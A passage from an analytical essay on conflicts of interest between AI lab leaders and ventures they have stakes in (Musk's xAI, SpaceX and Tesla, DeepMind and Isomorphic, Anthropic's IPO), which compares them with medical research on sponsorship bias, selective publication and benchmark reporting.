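Sierra has also produced a test that labs use to advertise their models. In 2024 its researchers released τ-bench, which measures how well a model can serve a simulated customer while following a company's rules, and OpenAI has since reported scores on it. In the original paper, OpenAI's GPT-4o, then among the best models, completed fewer than half of the tasks, even though the test could have been an opportunity for favoritism. Sierra also published the tasks and the code, so anyone can rerun the test, and the scores are among the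 easiest claims discussed here to check.

### Grok in Elon Musk's companies

Musk founded xAI, the lab that makes the chatbot Grok. His social network, X, became part of xAI, and his rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Grok and X therefore belong to SpaceX, while Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, is still separate and has its own shareholders.

Grok answers questions on X and has been a voice assistant in Tesla's cars since July 2025. According to *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (Manuel, 2026), SpaceX reported in its IPO prospectus that Grok's features have about 117 million monthly users, out of roughly 550 million for the AI business as a whole. These figures reflect X's reach as much as Grok's quality. SpaceX also claimed in the prospectus that Grok will "enable humanity to understand the universe", which can't be verified. But outsiders can test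 Grok itself because it is on sale, unlike the model OpenAI built for Retro.

The filings give far more financial detail than anything OpenAI has published about Altman's companies. Electrek (2026) reports from the prospectus that SpaceX bought $144 million in goods and services from Tesla in 2025, up from $4 million the year before, and that xAI bought another $506 million. Much of this was for batteries. A Verge article reposted on techyes.pages.dev (2026) puts purchases of Megapacks, Tesla's giant storage batteries, at $697 million over two years. There is less detail on two joint projects, Terafab, which is meant to make chips, and Macrohard, which is meant to build AI software. Electrek found that neither had final financial terms or an agreement on who would own the inventions.

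Under the formula for two stakes, Musk gains when value moves from Tesla to SpaceX, because he owns a larger share of SpaceX. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, an amended version of the prospectus, attributes up to 6.4 billion shares to him, including options, or a little under half of the company. If he owns 20% of Tesla, moving $100 million in value from Tesla to SpaceX would gain him about $28 million. He would lose the same amount if the value moved the other way. Tesla's shareholders therefore have more reason than SpaceX's to worry about the price of Grok and of those batteries. Tesla's investment in xAI did turn into nearly 19 million SpaceX shares, but that is only about 0.15% of the company.

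Disclosure is less useful if shareholders can't act on what they learn. SpaceX is incorporated in Texas, and its prospectus says that a shareholder who challenges a deal because a director had an interest in it must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Proof that the price was unfair would probably not be enough. Shareholders who want to sue on the company's behalf must together hold 3% of its shares, which would be worth $37.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation SpaceX had after it merged with xAI. SpaceX's *DRS/A*, an earlier draft, says the company will use Nasdaq's exemptions from some governance rules for companies controlled by one shareholder.

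The directors who might object on the companies' behalf have ties of their own. World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments* describes more than $20 billion in equipment lease obligations between companies linked to xAI and an investment firm. The firm's founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. *Tesla (TSLA) proxy shows a board getting ready for a SpaceX merger* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the chair of the Tesla committee that sets Musk's pay is also a SpaceX director.

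In October 2026, SpaceX's board set up a special committee to consider a merger, and Tesla's board set up one to explore a deeper relationship, according to Law360's *SpaceX, Tesla Special Committees Review Potential Merger*. *SpaceX and Tesla, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that Tesla's lenders had already agreed in September to allow a merger with a company Musk controls, provided that two agencies rate the debt as investment grade for 90 days. A merger would end the conflict over Grok, since all the shareholders would own shares in the same company. But the merger would itself be a deal between two companies in which Musk has different stakes, and it would be far bigger than any battery contract. Some of his pay awards at Tesla would also pay out quickly in a merger, according to Lambert.

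### Isomorphic Labs and AlphaFold 3

Demis Hassabis runs both Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI lab, and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company that Alphabet started in 2021. Any personal stake he has in Isomorphic doesn't seem to be public. Even without one, he is responsible for the success of both companies, and their interests may conflict. For example, publishing a method could earn the lab scientific credit but weaken the drug company's advantage over competitors.

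AlphaFold, a program that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins, made this conflict visible. In July 2021, a few months before Alphabet announced Isomorphic, DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 with its code, and biologists around the world adopted it. DeepMind and Isomorphic developed AlphaFold 3 together and published it in *Nature* in May 2024 without the code. AlphaFold 3 can also predict how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs, and DeepMind reported that it was at least 50% more accurate than existing methods for such interactions.

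Scientists could use AlphaFold 3 through a website, but the site limited the number of predictions they could make each day and didn't let them predict how a new drug candidate would bind to its target. Predicting this binding was the most valuable use for Isomorphic and the part of the claim that outsiders most wanted to test. Hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest to *Nature*. Roland Dunbrack, who had reviewed the paper for the journal, said he had asked for the code and never received it.

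DeepMind gave both safety and commercial reasons for its caution. It had consulted more than 50 experts, partly about whether the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Pushmeet Kohli, who leads its science research, also said that the company had to balance access for scientists against Isomorphic's ability to pursue drug discovery. His candor was helpful, but outsiders still couldn't tell how much of the restriction was for safety, because a lab may well impose the same limits to prevent misuse as to protect a sister company's lead.

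After the protests, DeepMind promised to release the code within six months, and did so in November 2024. Academics could request the trained model for non-commercial use. By then other groups were building their own versions from the published description. The startup Chai Discovery and a team at MIT both reported accuracy close to AlphaFold 3's, which is good evidence that the original claim was sound. The conflict seems to have affected how soon outsiders could check the result and who could profit from it.

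Isomorphic's newer claims are harder to check. In February 2026 it said its new drug design system had more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how drug-like molecules bind to proteins unlike those in the training data. It published a technical report with scores but released neither the model nor enough detail to rebuild it. The test is public, so outsiders can run AlphaFold 3 on it, but they can't run the new system. As a commercial company, Isomorphic has no obligation to share its methods, but it could let someone else check the system's accuracy by having it predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. This kind of test first showed how accurate AlphaFold 2 was.

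### Anthropic's owners, suppliers and directors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion worth, according to Anthropic (2026). US rules require listed companies to report dealings worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a large shareholder has a material interest. OpenAI has not had to publish anything comparable about Altman. The rule is hard to apply to some of these cases. OpenAI and Retro exchanged a model for laboratory work without any payment, so someone would have to estimate the dollar value of the exchange to know whether it exceeded $120,000.

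The most prominent ties in Anthropic's contracts are the reverse of Altman's, because companies that do business with the lab own parts of it. Google and Amazon hold stakes in Anthropic, supply its computing power and resell its models (PPC Land, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue and no plan*, 2026). In one quarter of 2026, Amazon booked more income from its Anthropic investment than from its whole advertising business. When Amazon recommends Claude to its cloud customers, it is promoting the product of a company it partly owns.

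Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reviewed the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus. The chipmaker Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion in interest-bearing notes instead of cash for chip rent. Two charities that own shares have permanently given their votes to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which gives him influence but no claim to the money. Anthropic redacted many prices and revenue targets, as the rules allow when it considers them confidential and not material. Outsiders can therefore learn that a deal exists but may be unable to judge whether the price was fair.

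Anthropic's structure gives some power to people without a financial interest. According to its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose members are meant to be "financially disinterested" can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

But the directors the trust chooses can have outside interests. One of them, Vas Narasimhan, is the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced his appointment, it praised his experience in getting more than 35 new medicines developed and approved. The prospectus includes a case study of Lilly, a customer that competes with Novartis, so he could end up discussing plans that affect a rival. Novartis has also worked with Isomorphic since 2024. Anthropic would have trouble finding someone who knew as much about medicine and had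 no such ties.

### The limits of case reports

These cases are a poor sample because of how they came to light. Reuters could report Altman's holdings because Musk sued OpenAI and his lawyers obtained the list. Musk owns a competing lab, so he had the motive and the money to look. The jury then found that he had filed his case too late (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman are accusing each other of scamming investors*). The trial therefore produced documents and testimony but no verdict on whether Altman had favored his own investments. Musk's dealings are public mainly because SpaceX wanted to sell shares. Leaders of private labs who haven't been sued may have similar, unreported holdings.

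The list also became outdated almost immediately, because it valued Altman's holdings as of December 31, 2025, about two weeks before OpenAI announced its investment in Merge.

This kind of selection can make exaggeration look more common where leaders have stakes, even when it isn't. Suppose labs announce 100 results with ventures in which a leader has a stake and 100 with other partners, and 20 in each group are overstated. If journalists investigate half of the first group and a tenth of the second, they will find about ten overstated results in the first and two in the second. News readers would conclude that stakes make exaggeration five times as common, although the rate is 20% in both groups. The bias can also run the other way, because leaders may be better at concealing overstated results from ventures in which they have a stake.

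AlphaFold comes closest to a comparison because the same lab published one version on its own, before Alphabet had announced Isomorphic, and developed the next with Isomorphic. The lab became less open, as one would expect if the drug company's interests mattered, and Kohli's explanation supports that reading. But competition among labs and worry about biological weapons also grew between 2021 and 2024, and OpenAI, which had no drug company to protect, stopped publishing details of its main models in the same period. Two releases from a single lab are not enough to separate these causes.

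A proper study would start with every result that the labs announced over several years, including those with partners in which no leader had a stake. Reviewers would rate how well the evidence supported each claim, without knowing which results involved a leader's stake. Nobody seems to have done this for AI labs, but medical researchers have for decades made similar comparisons between company-funded drug trials and other trials.

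## What studies of sponsored medical research found

Companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, as the economist Tamar Oostrom notes in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024). A company that tests its own drug usually decides how to run the test, holds the data and gains from a good result, much like a lab that reports on its model's success at a venture. But other people often test the same drugs, so researchers can check whether company-funded trials get different results from the rest.

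### Reading the ratios

These comparisons mostly report their findings as risk ratios or odds ratios. One example is *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017), in which Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues took a random sample of 195 drug trials from the 2013 issues of major clinical journals and checked whether the principal investigators, the researchers in charge, had personal financial ties to the drug industry. The counts below come from Applied Clinical Trials' *Investigators' financial ties come under close scrutiny*.

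| | Positive result | Negative result | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator with a financial tie | 103 | 29 | 78% |
| No financial tie | 33 | 30 | 52% |

The risk ratio is one share divided by the other:

(103/132) / (33/63) ≈ 1.49

Trials whose investigators had ties were therefore about one and a half times as likely to be positive. The odds ratio uses odds instead of shares. With a tie, the odds of a positive result were 103 to 29, and without one they were 33 to 30:

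(103/29) / (33/30) ≈ 3.23

Both ratios describe the same 195 trials. When an outcome is common, as positive results are, the odds ratio is much further from 1 than the risk ratio. Reading the odds ratio of 3.23 as "three times as likely" therefore greatly overstates the difference. Researchers still use odds ratios because a standard method of adjusting for other differences between trials produces them.

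A 95% confidence interval shows how much a ratio might be off by chance. If researchers drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true ratio. A ratio of 1 means no difference, so an interval that includes 1 is consistent with no difference. Here the interval for the risk ratio runs from about 1.16 to 1.92, which is entirely above 1.

### The Cochrane review

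*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, is the standard work on company funding. It was written for Cochrane, an organization that publishes systematic reviews, in which researchers follow fixed rules to gather all the studies they can find on a question. Lundh and colleagues found 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. Their search ended in 2015, and the 2017 version was still current in August 2026.

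| How sponsored studies compared with others | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable results on whether the product works | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Favorable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Favorable overall conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

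If 50 of every 100 independent studies favored a product, a risk ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies did. The difference is moderate, and many sponsored studies would have favored the product whoever funded them. There is too little evidence on harms to show a difference in either direction. This limits how well the review applies to safety judgments, because a study of harms is the closest thing in medicine to a lab's assessment of how dangerous its model is.

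The reviewers also checked whether sponsored studies were worse by the usual standards. A well-run trial assigns patients to treatments at random, conceals the next assignment from the staff enrolling patients, keeps track of dropouts, and blinds people to who is getting which treatment. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of these points and better on blinding. The ratings showed no difference in selective reporting of outcomes. Someone grading the studies with the standard checklist would have rated the sponsored ones slightly higher and had no warning that their results were more favorable.

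Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship leads to more favorable results through a bias that the checklists miss. Their comparison does not fully support this, because one would also expect equal quality scores if companies ran honest trials of better drugs. The reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

### Personal ties

The study by Ahn and colleagues is a closer match for a lab leader's stake in a venture because it covers investigators' personal financial ties, whereas company funding is an institutional interest. Of the 397 investigators in the sample, 58% had a financial tie. The most common was payment for advice or consulting, reported by 39%, while 20% reported payment for speaking.

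Trials run by investigators with ties still had higher odds of positive results after the researchers adjusted for funding source, trial size and other features. The odds ratio was 3.37, with a confidence interval from 1.43 to 7.9, Applied Clinical Trials reports. The researchers adjusted for funding because more frequent company funding might alone have explained these trials' better results. Company funding had no clear link with positive results after adjustment.

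The effects of personal ties and company funding are hard to separate because investigators with ties tend to work on company-funded trials. Lundh and Bero's editorial, *The ties that bind*, gives this overlap as one reason why earlier studies of investigators' ties had conflicting results. With fewer than 200 trials, a statistical model can't separate the two effects well, and the interval is wide, so the study doesn't establish that only personal money matters. The causation could also run backward, because a company may hire as a consultant someone who already believes in its drug or has just run a successful trial of it. According to Wood's *Conflicting Results*, Salomeh Keyhani, one of the researchers, told the cardiology news site TCTMD that the study could show only an association, but that it would be "naive to think financial ties have no impact".

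Shares resemble a leader's stake even more closely than consulting fees do. *Self-declared stock ownership and association with positive trial outcome*, a study of trials in highly cited general medical journals, links authors' shareholdings with positive results. It found no such link for royalties or patents, but few authors had them. The study covers only trials with a yes-or-no outcome, such as survival. Many trials in those journals have company sponsors, so the author's interest is again hard to separate from the company's.

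Lab leaders, however, mostly judge what other people's results mean and what the lab should do about them, and seldom run the experiments themselves. People who write treatment guidelines and opinion pieces do similar work. *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) compared authors who had financial conflicts with authors who had none. Across 21 pooled studies, documents by conflicted authors were 1.26 times as likely to recommend the drug or device, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.44.

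The ratio for guidelines alone was the same, but *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* points out that its interval, 0.93 to 1.69, was consistent with no effect. Nejstgaard and colleagues stress this imprecision and the risk that conflicted authors differ from others in other ways. They couldn't tell whether nonfinancial interests affect recommendations. The result fits the idea that a stake sways judgment even when someone else produced the data, but it is weaker evidence than the figures on trial results.

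### Choosing a weak opponent

A company can influence a comparison before it begins by choosing what to compare its drug with, and at what dose. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006), in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In the abstracts of 30 company-sponsored trials, they replaced the drugs' names with letters and hid the doses. Two physicians who didn't know who the sponsors were then judged which drug each abstract favored, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs often reached opposite conclusions depending on which manufacturer had paid for them.

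The researchers then read the reports for anything that might explain this, and found several possible reasons:

- Competitors tested risperidone at up to 10 or 12 milligrams a day, although studies from the mid-1990s had pointed to an optimal range of 4 to 8, with more side effects and no extra benefit above it. The manufacturer's own trials used 2 to 6.
- Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 milligrams a day, although the most effective dose was 20.
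- Doctors must raise the doses of some drugs gradually. In a short trial, a rival that patients can take at full strength from the start has an advantage.
- Some trials aimed to show only that a drug was about as good as its rival, and counted it as equivalent if it had just over 60% of the rival's effect.

Each choice has a possible defense. For example, many of the doses followed the package insert. Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative and say they have no proof that these choices changed the results.

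A result that favors the sponsor can still be true. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* pooled 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine did better than both risperidone and quetiapine, and that risperidone did better than quetiapine. Two of the three claims in the earlier paper's title therefore seem to be true, and only the claim that quetiapine beats olanzapine conflicts with these results. From the three sponsored claims alone, a reader couldn't have told which one to doubt.

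OpenAI made a similar choice when it compared its SOX2 designs only with the natural protein.

### Trials that never reached a journal

Selective reporting means measuring several things and publishing the ones that look best. It is hard to detect because the evidence for it is unpublished. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, addressed this problem by using files from the FDA. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it intends to rely on with the FDA, specify in advance how it will analyze them, and submit the results and raw data. The researchers compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants with journal articles about the same trials.

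| FDA's judgment of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

In the FDA's files, 51% of the antidepressant trials were positive, but in the journals, 48 of 51 (94%) were. A doctor who had read every published article would have thought that antidepressant trials almost never fail.

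In the 11 trials that the FDA considered negative or questionable but journals published as positive, the drug had missed the primary outcome, the main measure named in advance. The articles presented a better result as though it were the main one. Nine articles omitted the primary outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

The drugs did work on average, but the benefit was modest. The effect size (the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the standard deviation of patients' scores) was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files. Selective reporting raised it to 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher, and the increase for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. This may be a closer parallel to AI claims than fraud or a useless product, because a lab can exaggerate what a model did even when the model is very good.

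Turner and colleagues couldn't determine why the disappointing trials weren't published. Companies and researchers may not have submitted them, or journal editors may have rejected them. Only the first explanation can apply to a lab that publishes on its own website.

Articles can also overstate results that they report in full. In the Cochrane review, conclusions matched the results less often in sponsored studies, with a risk ratio of 0.83. If conclusions matched in 90 of every 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 of every 100 sponsored ones. But researchers without company funding also overstate results, and counts of overstatement depend heavily on the definition. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* reports that 14% of cardiovascular trials with disappointing results presented them misleadingly, and cites another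 count in which 57% of abstracts contained such spin.

### The best of ten

Simple arithmetic shows how much a team can gain by choosing which measure to publish, even if every measure is unbiased. Suppose the team has ten equally good measures of the same thing, each equal to the true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The team publishes only the highest.

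The highest of the ten falls below a given level only if all ten do. For that to happen half the time, each measure must have a chance of 0.5^(1/10), or about 93.3%, of falling below it. In a normal distribution, 93.3% of values lie below a point 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. So the typical best result is 1.5σ too high, and its average is slightly higher still:

average of the best of ten ≈ true value + 1.54σ

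The excess is 0.56σ for the better of two measures, 1.16σ for the best of five and 1.87σ for the best of twenty. Most of the excess comes from the first few measures, so a team doesn't need to search through hundreds.

Suppose an AI tool truly speeds up a laboratory's work by 10%, and each measure of the speedup has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best of ten measures would show a speedup of about 25% on average. If the tool were useless, the best measure would still show about 15%. At the usual 5% cutoff, a useless tool would have a 22% chance of showing a statistically significant speedup on at least one measure (1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22).

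In practice, measures of the same experiment usually rise and fall together, which reduces the excess. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the excess drops from 1.54σ to 1.09σ, and the reported speedup from 25% to 21%. More data also reduces the excess: four times as many observations halve the error, and the best of ten independent measures then shows a speedup of about 18%.

The team could instead average all ten measures. If the errors are independent, the average has no upward bias and a standard error of about 3 points, so publishing all ten is also more accurate than publishing any one. Choosing one measure in advance also removes the bias, but the standard error is still 10 points.

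This can happen even when everyone is honest. A scientist who looks at ten graphs may sincerely believe that the clearest one is the most informative, when it is often the one that random error happened to favor most. Retro had several markers, days and protein designs to choose from, and labs have similar choices with AI benchmarks. Outsiders can't correct for this unless they know how many alternatives there were.

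### Whether companies just back better drugs

Companies have good reason to pay for trials they expect to succeed. A government may fund a trial because nobody knows whether a drug works, while a company that has spent years on a drug will try to drop the failures early. Sponsored trials could therefore have better results even without bias. The same could be true of leaders' ventures, since a leader would presumably invest in companies where the lab's models are likely to be useful.

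Oostrom tested this by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, the drug company Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, a rival's drug. Effexor was more effective in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding. The quality of the drugs can't explain the difference, since every trial compared the same two molecules, but chance might, since only three trials had other funding.

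She therefore assembled 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and made the same kind of comparison. For example, in trials of paroxetine against a placebo that paroxetine's maker had a part in, 47% of patients on the drug responded and 31% on the placebo, a gap of 16 percentage points. When the maker had no part, the figures were 25% and 23%, a gap of 2 points. The estimated effect of sponsorship for that pair is the difference between the two gaps, 14 points.

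Across all the pairs, a drug appeared 0.17 standard deviations more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. That is about half the average advantage of a drug over the placebo or the weakest treatment in its trial, which was 0.35 standard deviations. Sponsored drugs were also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective in their trial.

The objection is partly right. Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs and test them against weaker competitors. Raw comparisons, such as those in the Cochrane review, therefore reflect both bias and sensible investment. But a substantial gap in results remains when trials compare the same drugs.

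Her estimate falls to 0.10 if large trials count for more, and to about 0.14 after adjusting for how long a drug has been on the market. For antipsychotics alone, it is 0.09 and not statistically significant. The effect may be larger than it would be for other drugs, because psychiatrists rate the patients on scales that leave more room for judgment than a laboratory test.

Missing trials seem to explain most of the gap. Among sponsored drugs, good results were much more likely to be published in a journal than poor ones, while for unsponsored drugs the link between results and publication was weak. Oostrom estimated that about four trials had taken place for every one in her data. When she filled in the missing trials with copies of the unpublished ones she did have, the effect of sponsorship fell by about 90%. Under a milder assumption, it fell by about half. She describes this as a back-of-the-envelope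 exercise, since nobody knows the results of the missing trials.

By contrast, the features of trial design that Oostrom could measure, including dose, length and the patients' age and initial severity, explained only about 4% of the gap, though the margin of error allows for as much as 45%. Heres and colleagues' suspicions about doses are therefore still plausible, especially since most of Oostrom's trials involved antidepressants, but there is stronger evidence that unpublished trials contribute to the gap.

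### Evidence that points the other way

Researchers who compare trials on the same medical question have found smaller differences, or none. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, combined eight studies covering 2,725 trials. They divided the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in other trials, so a value below 1 means that effects were exaggerated in the commercially funded trials. The overall value was 0.95, but the interval ran from 0.85 to 1.06, which includes 1, so they found no clear link between funding and results.

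The results differed when the researchers separated studies of funding alone from studies of whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial. Funding alone made no clear difference (a ratio of 1.06). Where the funder might have influenced the design, conduct, analysis or reporting, the ratio was 0.88, which means that trials exaggerated the benefit by about 12% on average. The researchers had planned this split in advance, which makes the result more credible, but they say it needs confirmation.

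A larger project by some of the same people has gathered data on 4,936 trials. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, a 2022 conference abstract by Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues, reports a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (interval 0.84 to 0.96). The ratio comes from about a fifth of the trials and is not the project's main analysis.

Studies of single fields have had different results. In *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, 85% of company-funded trials met their main goal, compared with 67% of the others. The risk ratio was 1.27, the same as Cochrane's. Among trials with similar kinds of comparison treatment, however, the gap was smaller and not statistically significant, perhaps because the groups were small or because the choice of comparison treatment explained part of the gap.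 *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a 2026 review of 178 trials in hand surgery, reports no link between conflicts of interest and results that favored the funder. The study of cardiovascular trials that counted spin also found no link between company involvement and the size of effects, but only 12% of its trials were free of company funding, so the comparison group was small.

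These studies make it likely that funding biases results in some fields and has little or no such effect in others. They also suggest that funding does the most harm when the sponsor has control over the research.

### What registration changed

Medical journals began to act on unpublished trials in 2005. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, a group of leading journals, announced that its members would publish a new trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Registration creates a public list of trials, so outsiders can see which ones have no published results. It also records the planned outcomes, so outsiders can check whether the researchers later replaced one with a more favorable outcome.

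In Oostrom's data, sponsorship added about 0.22 standard deviations to a drug's apparent effectiveness in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 afterward. Among trials registered in advance, the estimated effect was close to zero. The drop after 2005 is statistically significant, but the difference between registered and unregistered trials is only borderline significant, and only 12% of the trials in her sample were ever registered.

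Registration may not fully explain the drop in bias. A US law passed in 2007 required many trials to report their results, and attitudes toward openness were changing in the same years. Better-informed companies may also have moved the bias into choices that the study couldn't measure. Still, the timing and the importance of missing trials are both consistent with registration having helped.

In *P-hacking in Clinical Trials and How Incentives Shape the Distribution of Results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani looked for another sign of manipulation in ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry. If researchers adjust an analysis until it succeeds, an unusual number of results should be just barely statistically significant. They found no such cluster among the main outcomes of mid- and late-stage drug trials. Companies apparently didn't manipulate many borderline results in a registry where they had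 to declare their outcomes in advance.

But enforcement was poor. Oostrom's data contained results for only 23% of the 163 antidepressant trials that were registered from 2006 to 2010 and fitted her criteria. She cites a 2020 estimate that fewer than half of the trials covered by the reporting law complied with it, and that the government had never fined anyone. A register lets people notice that a result is missing, but someone still has to look for it and have a way to get it.

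Registering a trial also does not prevent a badly chosen comparison, because a company can register a trial that gives the rival drug at too high a dose, run it as planned and report every outcome.

### What carries over to a lab and a venture

Selective reporting is probably the finding that applies best to AI labs, because it depends on having many results and being free to choose among them. A lab and a venture can try a model on several problems, measure each in several ways and announce the one that went well. They have more freedom than drug companies do, since no rule makes them register experiments. There is also no equivalent of the FDA's files on antidepressants, so nobody could check lab announcements the way Turner and colleagues checked published trials.

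As in drug trials, the choice of comparison can bias a study of an AI deployment. A lab can usually find a respectable but weak baseline that makes its model look like an improvement. Competition between labs may not correct this bias. In Oostrom's data, the effect of sponsorship was larger when competing companies funded the trials (0.25 standard deviations) than when she compared company-funded trials with independent ones (0.16). The competing companies each produced slanted studies, and readers had to work out the truth from both sets.

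The finding about control is particularly relevant to Altman's companies. A drug company can pay for a trial and leave the work to a university, but OpenAI and Retro designed, ran, analyzed and wrote up their project between them. That would put it on the riskier side of Nejstgaard and colleagues' division. Ahn and colleagues' findings are harder to apply to a chief executive, who is further from the data than the people they studied, who ran the trials themselves. But a chief executive can decide which projects get staff and publicity, and a stake of $258 million is far larger than a typical speaking fee.

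Medicine also expects fuller disclosure. Under the 2025 version of CONSORT, a guideline for reporting trials, authors should declare their interests and describe any procedures that reduced the risk of influence (*CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*). On these points, OpenAI says only that its research team formed the collaboration in its announcement about Retro.

These numbers don't apply to AI labs. A risk ratio of 1.27 depends on how often drug trials succeed, what counts as success and how much a sponsor can influence, all of which are different for AI. Antidepressant articles exaggerated by a third, but that is not a reason to discount a lab's claim about a venture by the same amount.

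Some AI results leave little room for funding bias because anyone can check them. If a model writes a program that runs or a proof that a computer verifies, it doesn't matter who paid, though selective reporting can still mislead people about how often the model succeeds. Claims about faster research, better drug candidates or more effective proteins are closer to the medical cases, because outsiders must rely on the interested parties' own measurements.

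Drugs also stay the same for decades. Independent researchers were still testing Prozac long after its approval, which let Oostrom compare different sponsors. A lab may replace a model within months and may never release a custom model such as GPT-4b micro. By the time anyone else could run a comparable test, the model may no longer be available and the venture may already have raised its money.

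## What studies of AI research and benchmarks found

Three recent studies have counted companies' ties to research on social media and AI. None checked whether researchers with ties reached conclusions that suited the companies, the comparison that makes the medical studies informative. Benchmarks provide better evidence on results, because a lab and an outsider can both run the same standard set of problems on the same model.

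### Counting ties

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 articles about social media in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and some of their sister journals. They looked for authors who had worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, received money from them, or written papers with their employees. In 49% of the articles, at least one author had a tie recent enough to fall within the journal's disclosure period. Readers could find a tie somewhere in the article only 20% of the time. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

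This definition is broad, since one past paper with a company employee counts, and such collaborations were the most common kind of tie. But the researchers also missed many ties. Public records showed only 14% of the years in which, according to their CVs, the journals' academic editors had received company funding. Shareholdings, board seats and consulting, the ties that matter most for a lab leader, are even harder to find in such records.

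The study came closest to measuring influence when it compared research topics. Ties to companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. Companies may be steering researchers toward the first topic, or they may be funding people who already study it.

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analyzed 49,811 papers from ten leading conferences. Papers with industry funding had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for those with public or nonprofit funding and 10 for those with none. The gap is weak evidence of bias, because company money may buy publicity but also buys computing power and attracts strong teams.

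Their best-known figure, that 12% of industry-funded papers had high citation impact compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups, is less reliable. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers. A group has an h-index of 100 if 100 of its papers have at least 100 citations each. The index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this ratio tends to be higher for smaller groups, and the industry-funded group was by far the smallest.

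Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, studied papers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. They counted any company affiliation as a conflict of interest. By 2024, more than a third of papers had at least one author with such an affiliation.

| Field | Papers | What counted as a tie | Share with a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
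| Social media | 295 | Recent employment, funding or joint work with one of four companies | 49% |
| AI conferences, 2018 to 2022 | 49,811 | Company funding named in the acknowledgments | 10% |
| Language processing, 2000 to 2024 | 58,687 | An author with a company affiliation | 28% |

The share of papers with company ties depends heavily on how those ties are defined. In language processing, Gnewuch and Ruas found company funding in 11% of papers, well under half the share that Bosten and Kleinberg found by looking at affiliations. Neither measure would show a leader's stake in a venture.

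Evidence about biased findings in this field consists mostly of single examples. A 2025 article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues describes research at X, then called Twitter, on whether corrections written by users reduce the spread of misleading posts. The researchers measured the drop in sharing only after a correction appeared, when most of the sharing was over, so the effect looked much larger than it would have if they had counted all the sharing. This example shows how a choice of measure can make a company look better, but not how often that happens.

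### Lab scores and outside scores

Every lab has a stake in its own models' scores, but on average the scores labs report are barely higher than those outsiders get. This suggests that exaggeration is not widespread.

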